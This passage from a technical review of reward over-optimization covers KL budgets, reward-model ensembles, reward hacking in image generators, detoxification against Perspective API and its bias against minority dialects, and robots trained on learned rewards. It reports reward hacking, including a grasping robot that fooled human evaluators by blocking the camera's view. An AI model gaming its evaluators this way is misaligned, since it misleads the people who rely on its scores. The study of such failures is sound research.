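where K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, then, the search can find the best of 2M random draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only like the square root of the logarithm of their number. A divergence of K allows roughly the best of e^K draws. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization has no information left to use.

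Extra data therefore raises the theoretical ceiling slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 37%.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which the gold score was highest. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. For the larger proxies, the square root predicted significantly better. The theory's practical advice, to let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, would still hold if the curve were somewhat different. Nobody has yet tested the theory with human labels or with a model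 trained by reinforcement learning, and Aouad and colleagues list both as future work.

Engineers can also move the peak by collecting fresh labels during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times adds a gain of β · d · log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. In the invented example for reinforcement learning, four rounds would add about 1.5 to a peak of 1.1. The calculation breaks down for many short rounds, and its assumptions still need testing.

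### Ensembles

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus a multiple of the variance.

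Suppose five reward models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, because of the single score of 6. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so with a multiplier of 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The second answer scores 1.5 on both of these cautious measures, so it ranks higher on each.

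In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the plain average and the two cautious rules all beat single proxies, on average by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single proxy needed, eliminated it without a notable loss in performance.

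Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, with ensembles whose members were each pretrained from a different random seed. In a test on summaries, they used single reward models and both kinds of ensemble to pick the best of many candidates, then counted how often the large reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the unoptimized model. The rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the true score was also least likely to fall with separately pretrained ensembles.

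Chatbots trained for helpfulness formatted about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied twice as much from the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, which avoided errors in them. Ensembles of reward models didn't prevent any of this, because every member scored these changes as improvements.

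People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and all the reward models learned this preference from the same data. An ensemble detects errors only where its members disagree, and on answers far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training the models with different random seeds therefore gives some protection against errors specific to one model, but not against errors that all of them learn from the data.

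Most later work on ensembles has tried to reduce the computation they need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers and reports less over-optimization than with a single output layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on weights, called LoRA weights, worked better than ensembles of output layers. Members that share most of their weights are likely to share more of their errors, so these ensembles may protect less against over-optimization than ensembles of separate models.

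### Image generators trained on a score

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applied reward training to diffusion models. Its method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as an action and the score of the finished image as the reward, so steps that lead to high-scoring images become more likely. One of the rewards was the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP, fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so a generator might well score higher by producing paintings instead of photographs, whether or not the user wanted a painting.

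Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) proposed DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. DRaFT backpropagates the score's gradient through the last denoising steps to update the generator's weights. On the aesthetics predictor, it was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The comparison used new scores from DDPO's developers because a bug had affected the published ones.

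The methods that Clark and colleagues compared first produced better images of animals, then collapsed to very similar images with high scores, which they call reward hacking. They illustrate it with sample images from successive stages of training, which show the change but not when human ratings would have peaked. Other learned scores changed the images in other ways. Human Preference Score v2, a reward model trained on human preferences between generated images, generally led to more colorful and less photorealistic pictures.

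DRaFT stores what it learns in LoRA weights, separate from the original weights, so engineers can scale the LoRA weights up or down after training. Scaling them down is a kind of early stopping. Engineers could generate images at a quarter, half and full strength and ask people which they prefer.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes part of over-optimization to the training process instead of the reward. It focuses on primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning to hold on too strongly to what it learned early, and traces this bias to active neurons in the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. The paper reports less over-optimization with its method, TDPO-R, which counteracts the bias and takes the order of the denoising steps into account. If this explanation is right, two generators with the same score could differ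 in quality because they were trained differently. The experiments adjusted only LoRA weights, which prevented a full analysis of neurons inside the generator.

Reward hacking is still a problem in image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each common reward covers only one aspect of quality, such as beauty, human preference or agreement with the prompt, so a generator can exploit it. For example, an object detector can reward the presence of a requested bicycle but not the quality of the picture. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking by the same pattern as in language models, in which scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. According to the paper, early stopping halts training before image quality collapses but doesn't address the cause.

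### Better ratings, less variety

Suppose the warehouse retrains an image generator to score well on a model that predicts how staff would rate pictures of clear walkways. The learned score rises, and so do the ratings staff give to individual pictures. But eventually every picture shows the same bright aisle from the same angle.

Optimizing a generator against even a perfect reward model would make its pictures lose their variety, because the generator gets the highest average score by always returning its single best picture. This loss of variety is therefore not evidence that the reward model is wrong, and none of the pictures is a false accept. A more accurate score for single pictures would not restore the variety, although Clark and colleagues write that reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards.

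Whether this counts as over-optimization depends on what the warehouse wanted the pictures for. If it needed one picture for a safety poster, it has lost nothing. If the pictures are meant for training the camera model, the whole collection matters, and it started to become less useful when the dim and cluttered aisles disappeared. The ratings kept rising because nobody rated the collection as a whole. Chatbots that answer with lists half the time raise the same question, because each list may be fine by itself.

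A KL penalty can preserve variety in the output, a benefit that Gao and colleagues' average gold score would not have shown. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal generator returns picture y with probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), which has the same form as the target of classifier guidance. Suppose two kinds of picture were equally common before optimization and their scores differ by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the higher-scoring kind makes up 73% of the output. With λ = 0.01, the other kind appears about once in 22,000 pictures.

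The warehouse could also have staff rate sheets of twenty pictures instead of single ones. Staff would then notice the repetition, and their ratings could fall while the learned score was still rising.

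## Detoxifying language models against toxicity classifiers

Language models learn from web pages, some of them abusive, so a model can answer a harmless prompt with an insult. Developers try to prevent this through detoxification, which means optimizing the model's output against a toxicity classifier. They can reduce the share of outputs that the classifier flags as toxic almost to zero, and human raters agree that the text becomes less toxic. But the raters also judge that most of the few outputs still flagged are harmless, and the models get worse at handling minority dialects and text about minorities.

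### Perspective API and its benchmark

Most of this work relies on Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it since 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The learned predicate is "this text is not toxic", and a text usually passes if it scores below 0.5. A false reject is a harmless text with a high score, and a false accept is a toxic text with a low one.

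*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) is a benchmark built on Perspective. It takes 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four equal ranges of the Perspective score, and cuts each sentence in half. A language model completes each first half 25 times, and Perspective scores the completions. The "probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2, it was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on non-toxic ones.

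Because one high score in 25 is enough to count as toxicity, rare classifier errors add up. If Perspective wrongly scored 1% of harmless texts as toxic, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a probability of toxicity of 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%. Perspective was also trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, which differ from what a language model writes. When three of the researchers judged texts, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2.

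### Filtering, rejecting and steering

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) tested three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

Welbl and colleagues filtered training data by scoring C4 with Perspective, deleting every document above a threshold and training a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter deleted a lot of text that Perspective had rated as probably non-toxic.

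Output rejection discards some of a model's completions without changing the model. The system generates a completion, scores it, and returns it if the toxicity score is below 0.01. Otherwise it tries again, and after four attempts it returns the completion with the lowest score. Welbl and colleagues scored the completions with a separate classifier so that they would not be using Perspective for both selection and evaluation, as they did when filtering training data.

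Steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. The method, PPLM, comes from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stores a numerical record H of the text so far, which it uses to choose the next token. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates p(a|H), the probability that the text has a wanted attribute a, such as being non-toxic. Before each new token, PPLM alters the record by an amount ΔH, which starts at zero and follows the classifier's gradient:

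ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH).

Here α is the step size, and the exponent γ controls how strongly the update scales with the gradient's length. After 3 to 10 such steps, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the altered record and samples a token, with its weights unchanged throughout.

This is a gradient search against a learned predicate, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that, left unchecked, it quickly produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text drifts toward word sequences that the language model considers very unlikely. They use the unaltered model as a prior in two ways. The update also minimizes the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered predictions, as the penalties in reinforcement learning do, and each token comes from a blend of the two predictions:

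probability ∝ p̃^w · p^(1−w),

where p̃ is the altered prediction, p is the original one, and w is usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

Suppose steering raises one token's probability from one in a million to 50% and leaves another's at 30%. With w = 0.8, the blended weights are 0.036 and 0.3, so the first token is about an eighth as likely as the second. With w = 0.95, the weights are 0.26 and 0.3, so the two are almost equally likely. The blend is therefore a fairly weak prior at the upper end of the range. Dathathri and colleagues also discarded very repetitive texts, and Welbl and colleagues did the same before showing PPLM's outputs to people.

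The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 outputs scores above 0.5.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output rejection | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Filtering the data and rejecting outputs produced most of the effect. Together they reached 0.01, 0.01 and 0.08 without PPLM, and adding it changed almost nothing on this measure.

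### The outputs that still fail

To check whether the text had really improved, Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 completions from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per completion. They oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the results to correct for this. Average toxicity as people rated it fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score, so optimizing against the classifier did make the text less toxic on average. People also found the detoxified text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt as before.

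As Welbl and colleagues combined more detoxification methods, the average Perspective score of texts that still scored above 0.75 stayed around 0.85, while people's average toxicity rating of those texts fell almost to zero. After strong detoxification, most of them were false rejects, including a tasting note for a Belgian-style beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Only three of the rated texts scored above 0.75 with all three methods combined, so the evidence for the strongest setting is thin, but the trend was already visible in weaker settings.

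Successful detoxification makes toxic text rare, so nearly every remaining alarm can be false even if the classifier hasn't become any worse. Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues read Jigsaw's score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. At best, the score is a probability only for such an even mix, where a score of 0.85 means odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.7 to 1, that the text is toxic. If only one text in five is toxic, and the texts are otherwise similar, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%. If one text in 1,000 is toxic, the probability is 0.6%.

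The remaining texts also show what the classifier responds to. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. After filtering at 0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring outputs. The share of high-scoring outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. In a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false rejects, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

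People also disagreed about toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Raters were unsure about sarcasm, neutral reports of violent crime, and insults aimed at hateful groups. For such texts, as for the transparent film on the walkway, the intended label may not be settled.

Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity or only worsen the side effects. If nearly all the remaining high-scoring texts are harmless, lowering the scores mostly stops the model from writing some harmless things, such as lesson advertisements and friendly sentences about gay people.

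### What the models lost

Developers can see part of this damage in how well a model predicts text. The usual measure is the loss per token, the average of −ln of the probability the model gave each actual next token, so lower is better. Filtering the training data at 0.05 raised the loss on C4 from 2.37 to 2.66, slightly worse than the 2.62 of an unfiltered model less than a third the size. On LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use distant context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the small unfiltered model's 41.9%. Part of the increase in loss was intended, since a detoxified model should be bad at predicting abuse. The loss rose most, by 34%, on documents that scored 0.5 or more, but it also rose by 7% on documents that scored below 0.1.

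Filtering raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among sentences about four ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English (AAE) than for tweets in White-Aligned English, the comparison dialect. Perspective had scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the White-Aligned English tweets.

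When Welbl and colleagues used these tweets as prompts, the filtered model still had a higher probability of toxicity, as scored by Perspective, for AAE (0.22) than for White-Aligned English (0.14). People rated the average toxicity of its completions at 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for White-Aligned English, with standard errors about as large as the ratings. The human ratings therefore did not show the dialect gap in Perspective's scores, although with 100 completions per group they could have missed a small gap.

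In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same harm in GPT-2 with four detoxification methods, including PPLM. PPLM multiplied the perplexity (e raised to the loss per token) of non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English by 2.1, and that of non-toxic tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3. Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. With GeDi, a method that combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model, the perplexity of AAE tweets was about three times that of White-Aligned English tweets before detoxification and almost 400 times at an extreme strength.

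They also asked crowdworkers to compare completions from detoxified models with GPT-2's. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi's completions over GPT-2's for staying on topic only half as often for AAE prompts as for other prompts.

Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the data used to train the classifiers. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with AAE and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in others. A classifier that learns these associations labels harmless texts as toxic, and every method that relies on the classifier steers the model away from such texts. Some of the loss probably arises instead because the training data were comments and the test data were tweets.

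Perspective's own benchmark cannot reveal this harm, because a model's score improves when it stops writing harmless texts that Perspective would flag as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. When one classifier does both, it wrongly removes harmless text from the training data and then gives the model a better score for not writing such text.

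### Small changes in loss, large changes in output

The loss is a poor detector of some of this harm. Suppose a filter draws a text x from the model, accepts it with probability c(x), and otherwise draws again until it accepts one. The filtered system then produces x with probability

p′(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z,

where p(x) is the original probability and Z is the average acceptance rate over all texts. Z cannot exceed 1, so dividing by it never makes p′(x) smaller. If the filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, then p′(x) ≥ ε · p(x). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens n shows that filtering raises the loss per token by at most

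−ln(ε) / n.

In the bound that Welbl and colleagues prove, ε is the lowest probability of acceptance across all texts, including those that fail the classifier. Z is the share of texts that pass, and it can be much higher than ε.

With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the loss per token rises by at most 1.386/100, or about 0.014, which is small next to a loss of 2.37. If 10% of a model's texts mention women, and a biased filter accepts a quarter of these and all of the others, then Z is 0.925 and the share of texts that mention women falls from 10% to 2.7%. This is a drop of nearly three quarters, but the usual measure, loss per token, rises by only 0.013 on these texts, or about half a percent.

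The bound is tight because the filter makes one decision per text, and the loss averages the effect of that decision over all the text's tokens. Even at ε = 10⁻⁸, where the model would practically never mention women, the loss can rise by at most 0.18 for texts of 100 tokens. Filtering the training data at 0.05 raised the loss by 0.29.

The proof covers a filter that keeps drawing samples, but the filter in the experiment stopped after four. Welbl and colleagues calculated that picking the best-scoring of four outputs would raise the loss by no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for each gender and ethnic group. They warn that these small, similar numbers don't rule out bias, although a large difference in loss between groups would be evidence of it. Xu and colleagues left their output filter out of the perplexity comparison because it doesn't change the underlying model, so the comparison could not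 have shown any bias in that filter.

### Toxic text that passes

These studies show false rejects and lost coverage much more clearly than toxic text passing as clean, partly because of how people looked for errors. A false accept has a low toxicity score, so it is hard to find among thousands of harmless texts that also score low.

Still, the human ratings are some indirect evidence that detoxification did not merely replace obvious abuse with abuse that Perspective misses. If it had, the average human toxicity rating should not have fallen so steadily, because Welbl and colleagues drew 35% of the rated texts from those that scored below 0.25.

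None of the three methods searches very hard for false accepts, either. Output rejection draws at most four texts, so by the density-ratio bound it makes no text more than four times as likely. Filtering the training data at 0.05 leaves 22% of the documents, so toxic documents that score below 0.05 become about 4.5 times as common. PPLM follows a gradient, but the prior limits how far it can go.

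Reinforcement learning is where one would expect more trouble, because training can move a model much farther. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 1 minus the Perspective score as the reward, along with a KL penalty. In another run, they scored the text after every sentence and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score:

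reward for sentence j = P(sentences 1 to j−1) − P(sentences 1 to j),

where P is the Perspective score. Added up over a whole output, the intermediate scores cancel and leave a constant minus the final score. Both rewards therefore favor the same texts, and the second only tells the training process more precisely which sentence to blame.

They measured toxicity as the highest score among four outputs, averaged over prompts. It fell from 0.192 for the original model to 0.130 with one reward per output and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. In the sentence-level run, perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, a proxy for fluency, rose only from 9.58 to 9.77, and the outputs remained as varied as before, so the model had evidently not collapsed into gibberish or repetition.

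But Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, and Wu and colleagues did not report human toxicity ratings for these outputs. A model could get the same scores by writing cleaner text or by learning to be toxic in ways that Perspective misses. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge, and it scored an abusive word at 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Perspective also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so anything after that does not affect the score. This limit hardly matters for Wu and colleagues' model, whose outputs were at most 48 tokens long, but a model trained to write essays could exploit it.

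People could settle the question by rating random samples of low-scoring outputs from before and after training. If a larger share of the later sample is toxic, training has led the model to false accepts. The samples would have to be large, because false accepts may be rare.

### A classifier that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and told users that it could not announce every update, but all these experiments treat it as one fixed function. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Roughly 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

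The changes may well have been improvements, since companies retrain such models partly to correct biases, and lower scores could mean fewer false rejects. They still invalidate comparisons between scores from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place in the toxicity ranking without producing any new text. The average highest score among 25 outputs fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for a detoxification method published a few months earlier.

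Welbl and colleagues report a six-fold reduction on toxic prompts compared with the best earlier method, but they copied the earlier figure from Gehman and colleagues, who had obtained it about a year before. Some of the gain could therefore be due to a change in Perspective. The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 is more reliable because both numbers come from Welbl and colleagues' own experiments.

An unannounced update to Perspective replaces the predicate that developers are optimizing against. Like a second classifier, the new version can expose false accepts that worked only on the old one, but the developers did not plan this test and do not know when it happened.

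Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers will still be able to consult after the shutdown.

The available replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, learned from data that Jigsaw released, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors. OpenAI's moderation service always offers its latest model under the same name, so OpenAI can replace the model without users noticing. Developers can at least download an open classifier and keep the exact version they optimized against, which they can't do with Perspective. From 2027, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able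 to run Perspective on a new text, so if a model that developers filtered with it avoids a harmless subject, they won't be able to check whether Perspective would have rated texts about that subject as toxic.

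## Robots trained on learned rewards

A robot's reward model usually receives a camera image, whereas a toxicity classifier receives a chatbot's exact reply. The robot can change the image without changing anything people care about, so training it on a learned reward searches over both the robot's actions and the images the reward model receives.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without writing down a reward. People watched pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the totals R(A) and R(B) for two clips determine how likely a person is to prefer clip A:

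P(A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 73%. While the policy trained on the predicted reward, people kept comparing clips of its newest behavior, and the reward model kept learning from their answers.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A reward written by hand in two hours produced backflips that looked less elegant.

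OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, also shows the grasping robot's failure. The robot held its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators". The people judging the clips thought they saw a grasp and presumably preferred those clips. The reward model was trained to predict their choices, and as far as anyone can tell it did, so its false accept came from their judgments.

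The repair fits this reading. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and they did not need a better reward model. More comparisons of the old clips would only have reinforced the model's mistake.

Christiano and colleagues also report failures when all the comparisons were answered correctly. In one variant of their method, they collected comparisons only at the start of training and kept the reward model fixed afterward. The answers came from the true reward instead of people, and there were as many as in the standard method. The agents still did poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

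The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A likely reason is that beginners at Pong mostly lose points, so the early clips contained many examples of losing and few of scoring. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips didn't cover and that nobody was labeling. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

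### Success classifiers

People can also show a robot what success looks like. In the basic method, described in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), the user supplies images of the finished task, engineers train a classifier to distinguish these from other images, and the classifier's success probability becomes the robot's reward.

In Singh's example, the robot should push a green object onto a red marker. After training, the classifier gives a success probability of 1.0 while the object is still off the marker, because the policy has found an unusual arm movement that was not among the classifier's failure examples. To prevent this only with examples collected before training, the user would have to supply failures from every part of the space the robot could visit.

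In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced VICE, a method that takes its failure examples from the policy itself. VICE alternates between training the policy on the current classifier's reward and retraining the classifier to distinguish the user's success examples from the states the policy has just visited. If the policy finds a way to fool the classifier, images of the states where it did so become negative examples in the next round.

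At first sight this should ruin the reward, because a policy that improves will produce real successes, and these go in as negatives too. The arithmetic shows why it doesn't. Suppose each training batch is half goal images and half policy images. For an image o, let g(o) be its share among the goal images and p(o) its share among the policy's images. The classifier that fits the batches best gives

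D(o) = g(o) / (g(o) + p(o)).

The image of the peculiar arm movement never occurs among the goal images, so g = 0, and D falls to 0 as soon as the policy has produced it. Suppose for simplicity that all real successes look alike, so that g = 1 for them, and that a share q of the policy's images show success. Then D = 1/(1 + q) for a success. This is 1 before the robot has ever succeeded, 0.8 when a quarter of its images show success, and 0.5 when all of them do. D is 0 for failures by then, so successes still score higher.

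The floor of 0.5 depends on balanced batches. With nine policy images for every goal image, the value for real success would fall to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The floor also depends on the policy succeeding in the same variety of ways as the examples. If half the goal images show a book in the left slot of a shelf and half in the right, and the robot always uses the left, then D is 0.5/1.5, or a third, for the left slot and 1 for the right, so the reward pushes the robot toward the right-hand slot even though it is no better.

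Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* points out that a classifier trained this way can also fail early on, giving 0 to every state the robot has visited, so the robot gets no guidance until it reaches the goal. In practice, the classifier's imprecision helps, because states near the goal tend to score slightly higher than distant ones.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with reinforcement learning on the true success signal and with a fixed classifier trained on success examples and states from a random policy. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five trials, for policies rewarded at every time step.

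| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a spot 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder to a target | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot hardly got closer to its goal. When it was rewarded for reaching the goal at least once instead of at every step, it ended 3.93 m from the goal, farther than it had started. VICE did better than even the true reward signal on the two harder tasks, because a signal that is 0 everywhere except at the goal is hard to learn from.

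VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 success examples for these tasks, which is a lot to ask of a user. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the paper behind Singh's post, therefore adds questions to the user. From time to time the robot picks the image that the classifier scores highest among those it has collected, and a person labels it as success or failure. If the policy has found a false accept, this is where it is most likely to appear. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* reports these success rates on a real robot, with about 80 goal images per task, 25 to 75 questions where the method used them, and ten test trials each:

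| Method | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Putting a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of around 75%, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the first row and the last is too large to be luck. All the methods started from the same kind of goal images, so the difference came from labeling the states the policy reached.

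### When the robot's own successes count as failures

The argument for VICE assumes that the classifier can't tell the robot's successes from the user's, but a large network trained on few examples can. If the lighting was different on the day the user took the goal images, the network may learn to use that difference and give every image from the robot a low score, so the training procedure itself creates false rejects of perfectly finished tasks.

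Xu and Denil demonstrated this in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a relative of VICE that learns from complete demonstrations. As training on a simulated lifting task continued, GAIL's classifier kept recognizing the demonstrations it had trained on but became less and less likely to recognize new ones by the same expert.

They changed what the policy's data means. Its images are neither successes nor failures until somebody checks them, so Xu and Denil treat them as an unlabeled mixture in which a share η are successes. The average penalty on failures can then be worked out without having any labeled failures:

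(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(unlabeled) − η · L(successes).

L is the average penalty a group of images would receive if all of them were labeled failures. Suppose η is 0.5 and the penalty is 1 for every image that the classifier passes. If it passes all the demonstrations and half of the policy's images, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the classifier receives no penalty. Ordinary training would have given it a penalty of 0.5 and pushed it to find a difference between the demonstrations and the robot's successes. A flexible network can drive the right-hand side below zero by memorizing the demonstrations. Since a penalty cannot be negative, the method stops the estimate from falling far below zero.

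Xu and Denil also used the idea to guard a reward model trained on labeled states. A second classifier estimates whether a state resembles the labeled ones, and the robot receives the predicted reward only if it does. Otherwise the reward is 0. They tested this on a simulated walking robot and on a simulated arm that had to lift an object or stack two cubes, with five runs per method:

- The plain reward model did badly, and its errors were mostly false accepts.
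- Taking the lowest score of several reward models helped for a while on the walking task, but performance then deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states that the policy had reached.
- A guard trained in the ordinary way, with all the policy's states as negatives, eventually suppressed rewards that the robot had earned.
- The positive-unlabeled guard came close to training on the true reward in lifting and converged to the best performance in stacking.

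The results depend heavily on η, though. When it was too low, the classifier rejected every trajectory, and when it was too high, it accepted every one. Xu and Denil tried several values and found that 0.5 worked best in the lifting task, but the true share of successes, which η represents, changes as the robot improves. They left a principled way of setting η to future work.

### High test accuracy and bad behavior

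An engineer who trains a reward model from comparisons would normally check it on comparisons it hasn't seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how reliable that check is. They took three simulated tasks with a known true reward, generated behavior of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label which behavior was better in 52,326 pairs. The reward model's input contained all the information needed to judge the pairs correctly. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

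| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the much better policy trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. On the reaching task, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4. This is extreme over-optimization, because two of the three policies trained on learned rewards almost never succeeded.

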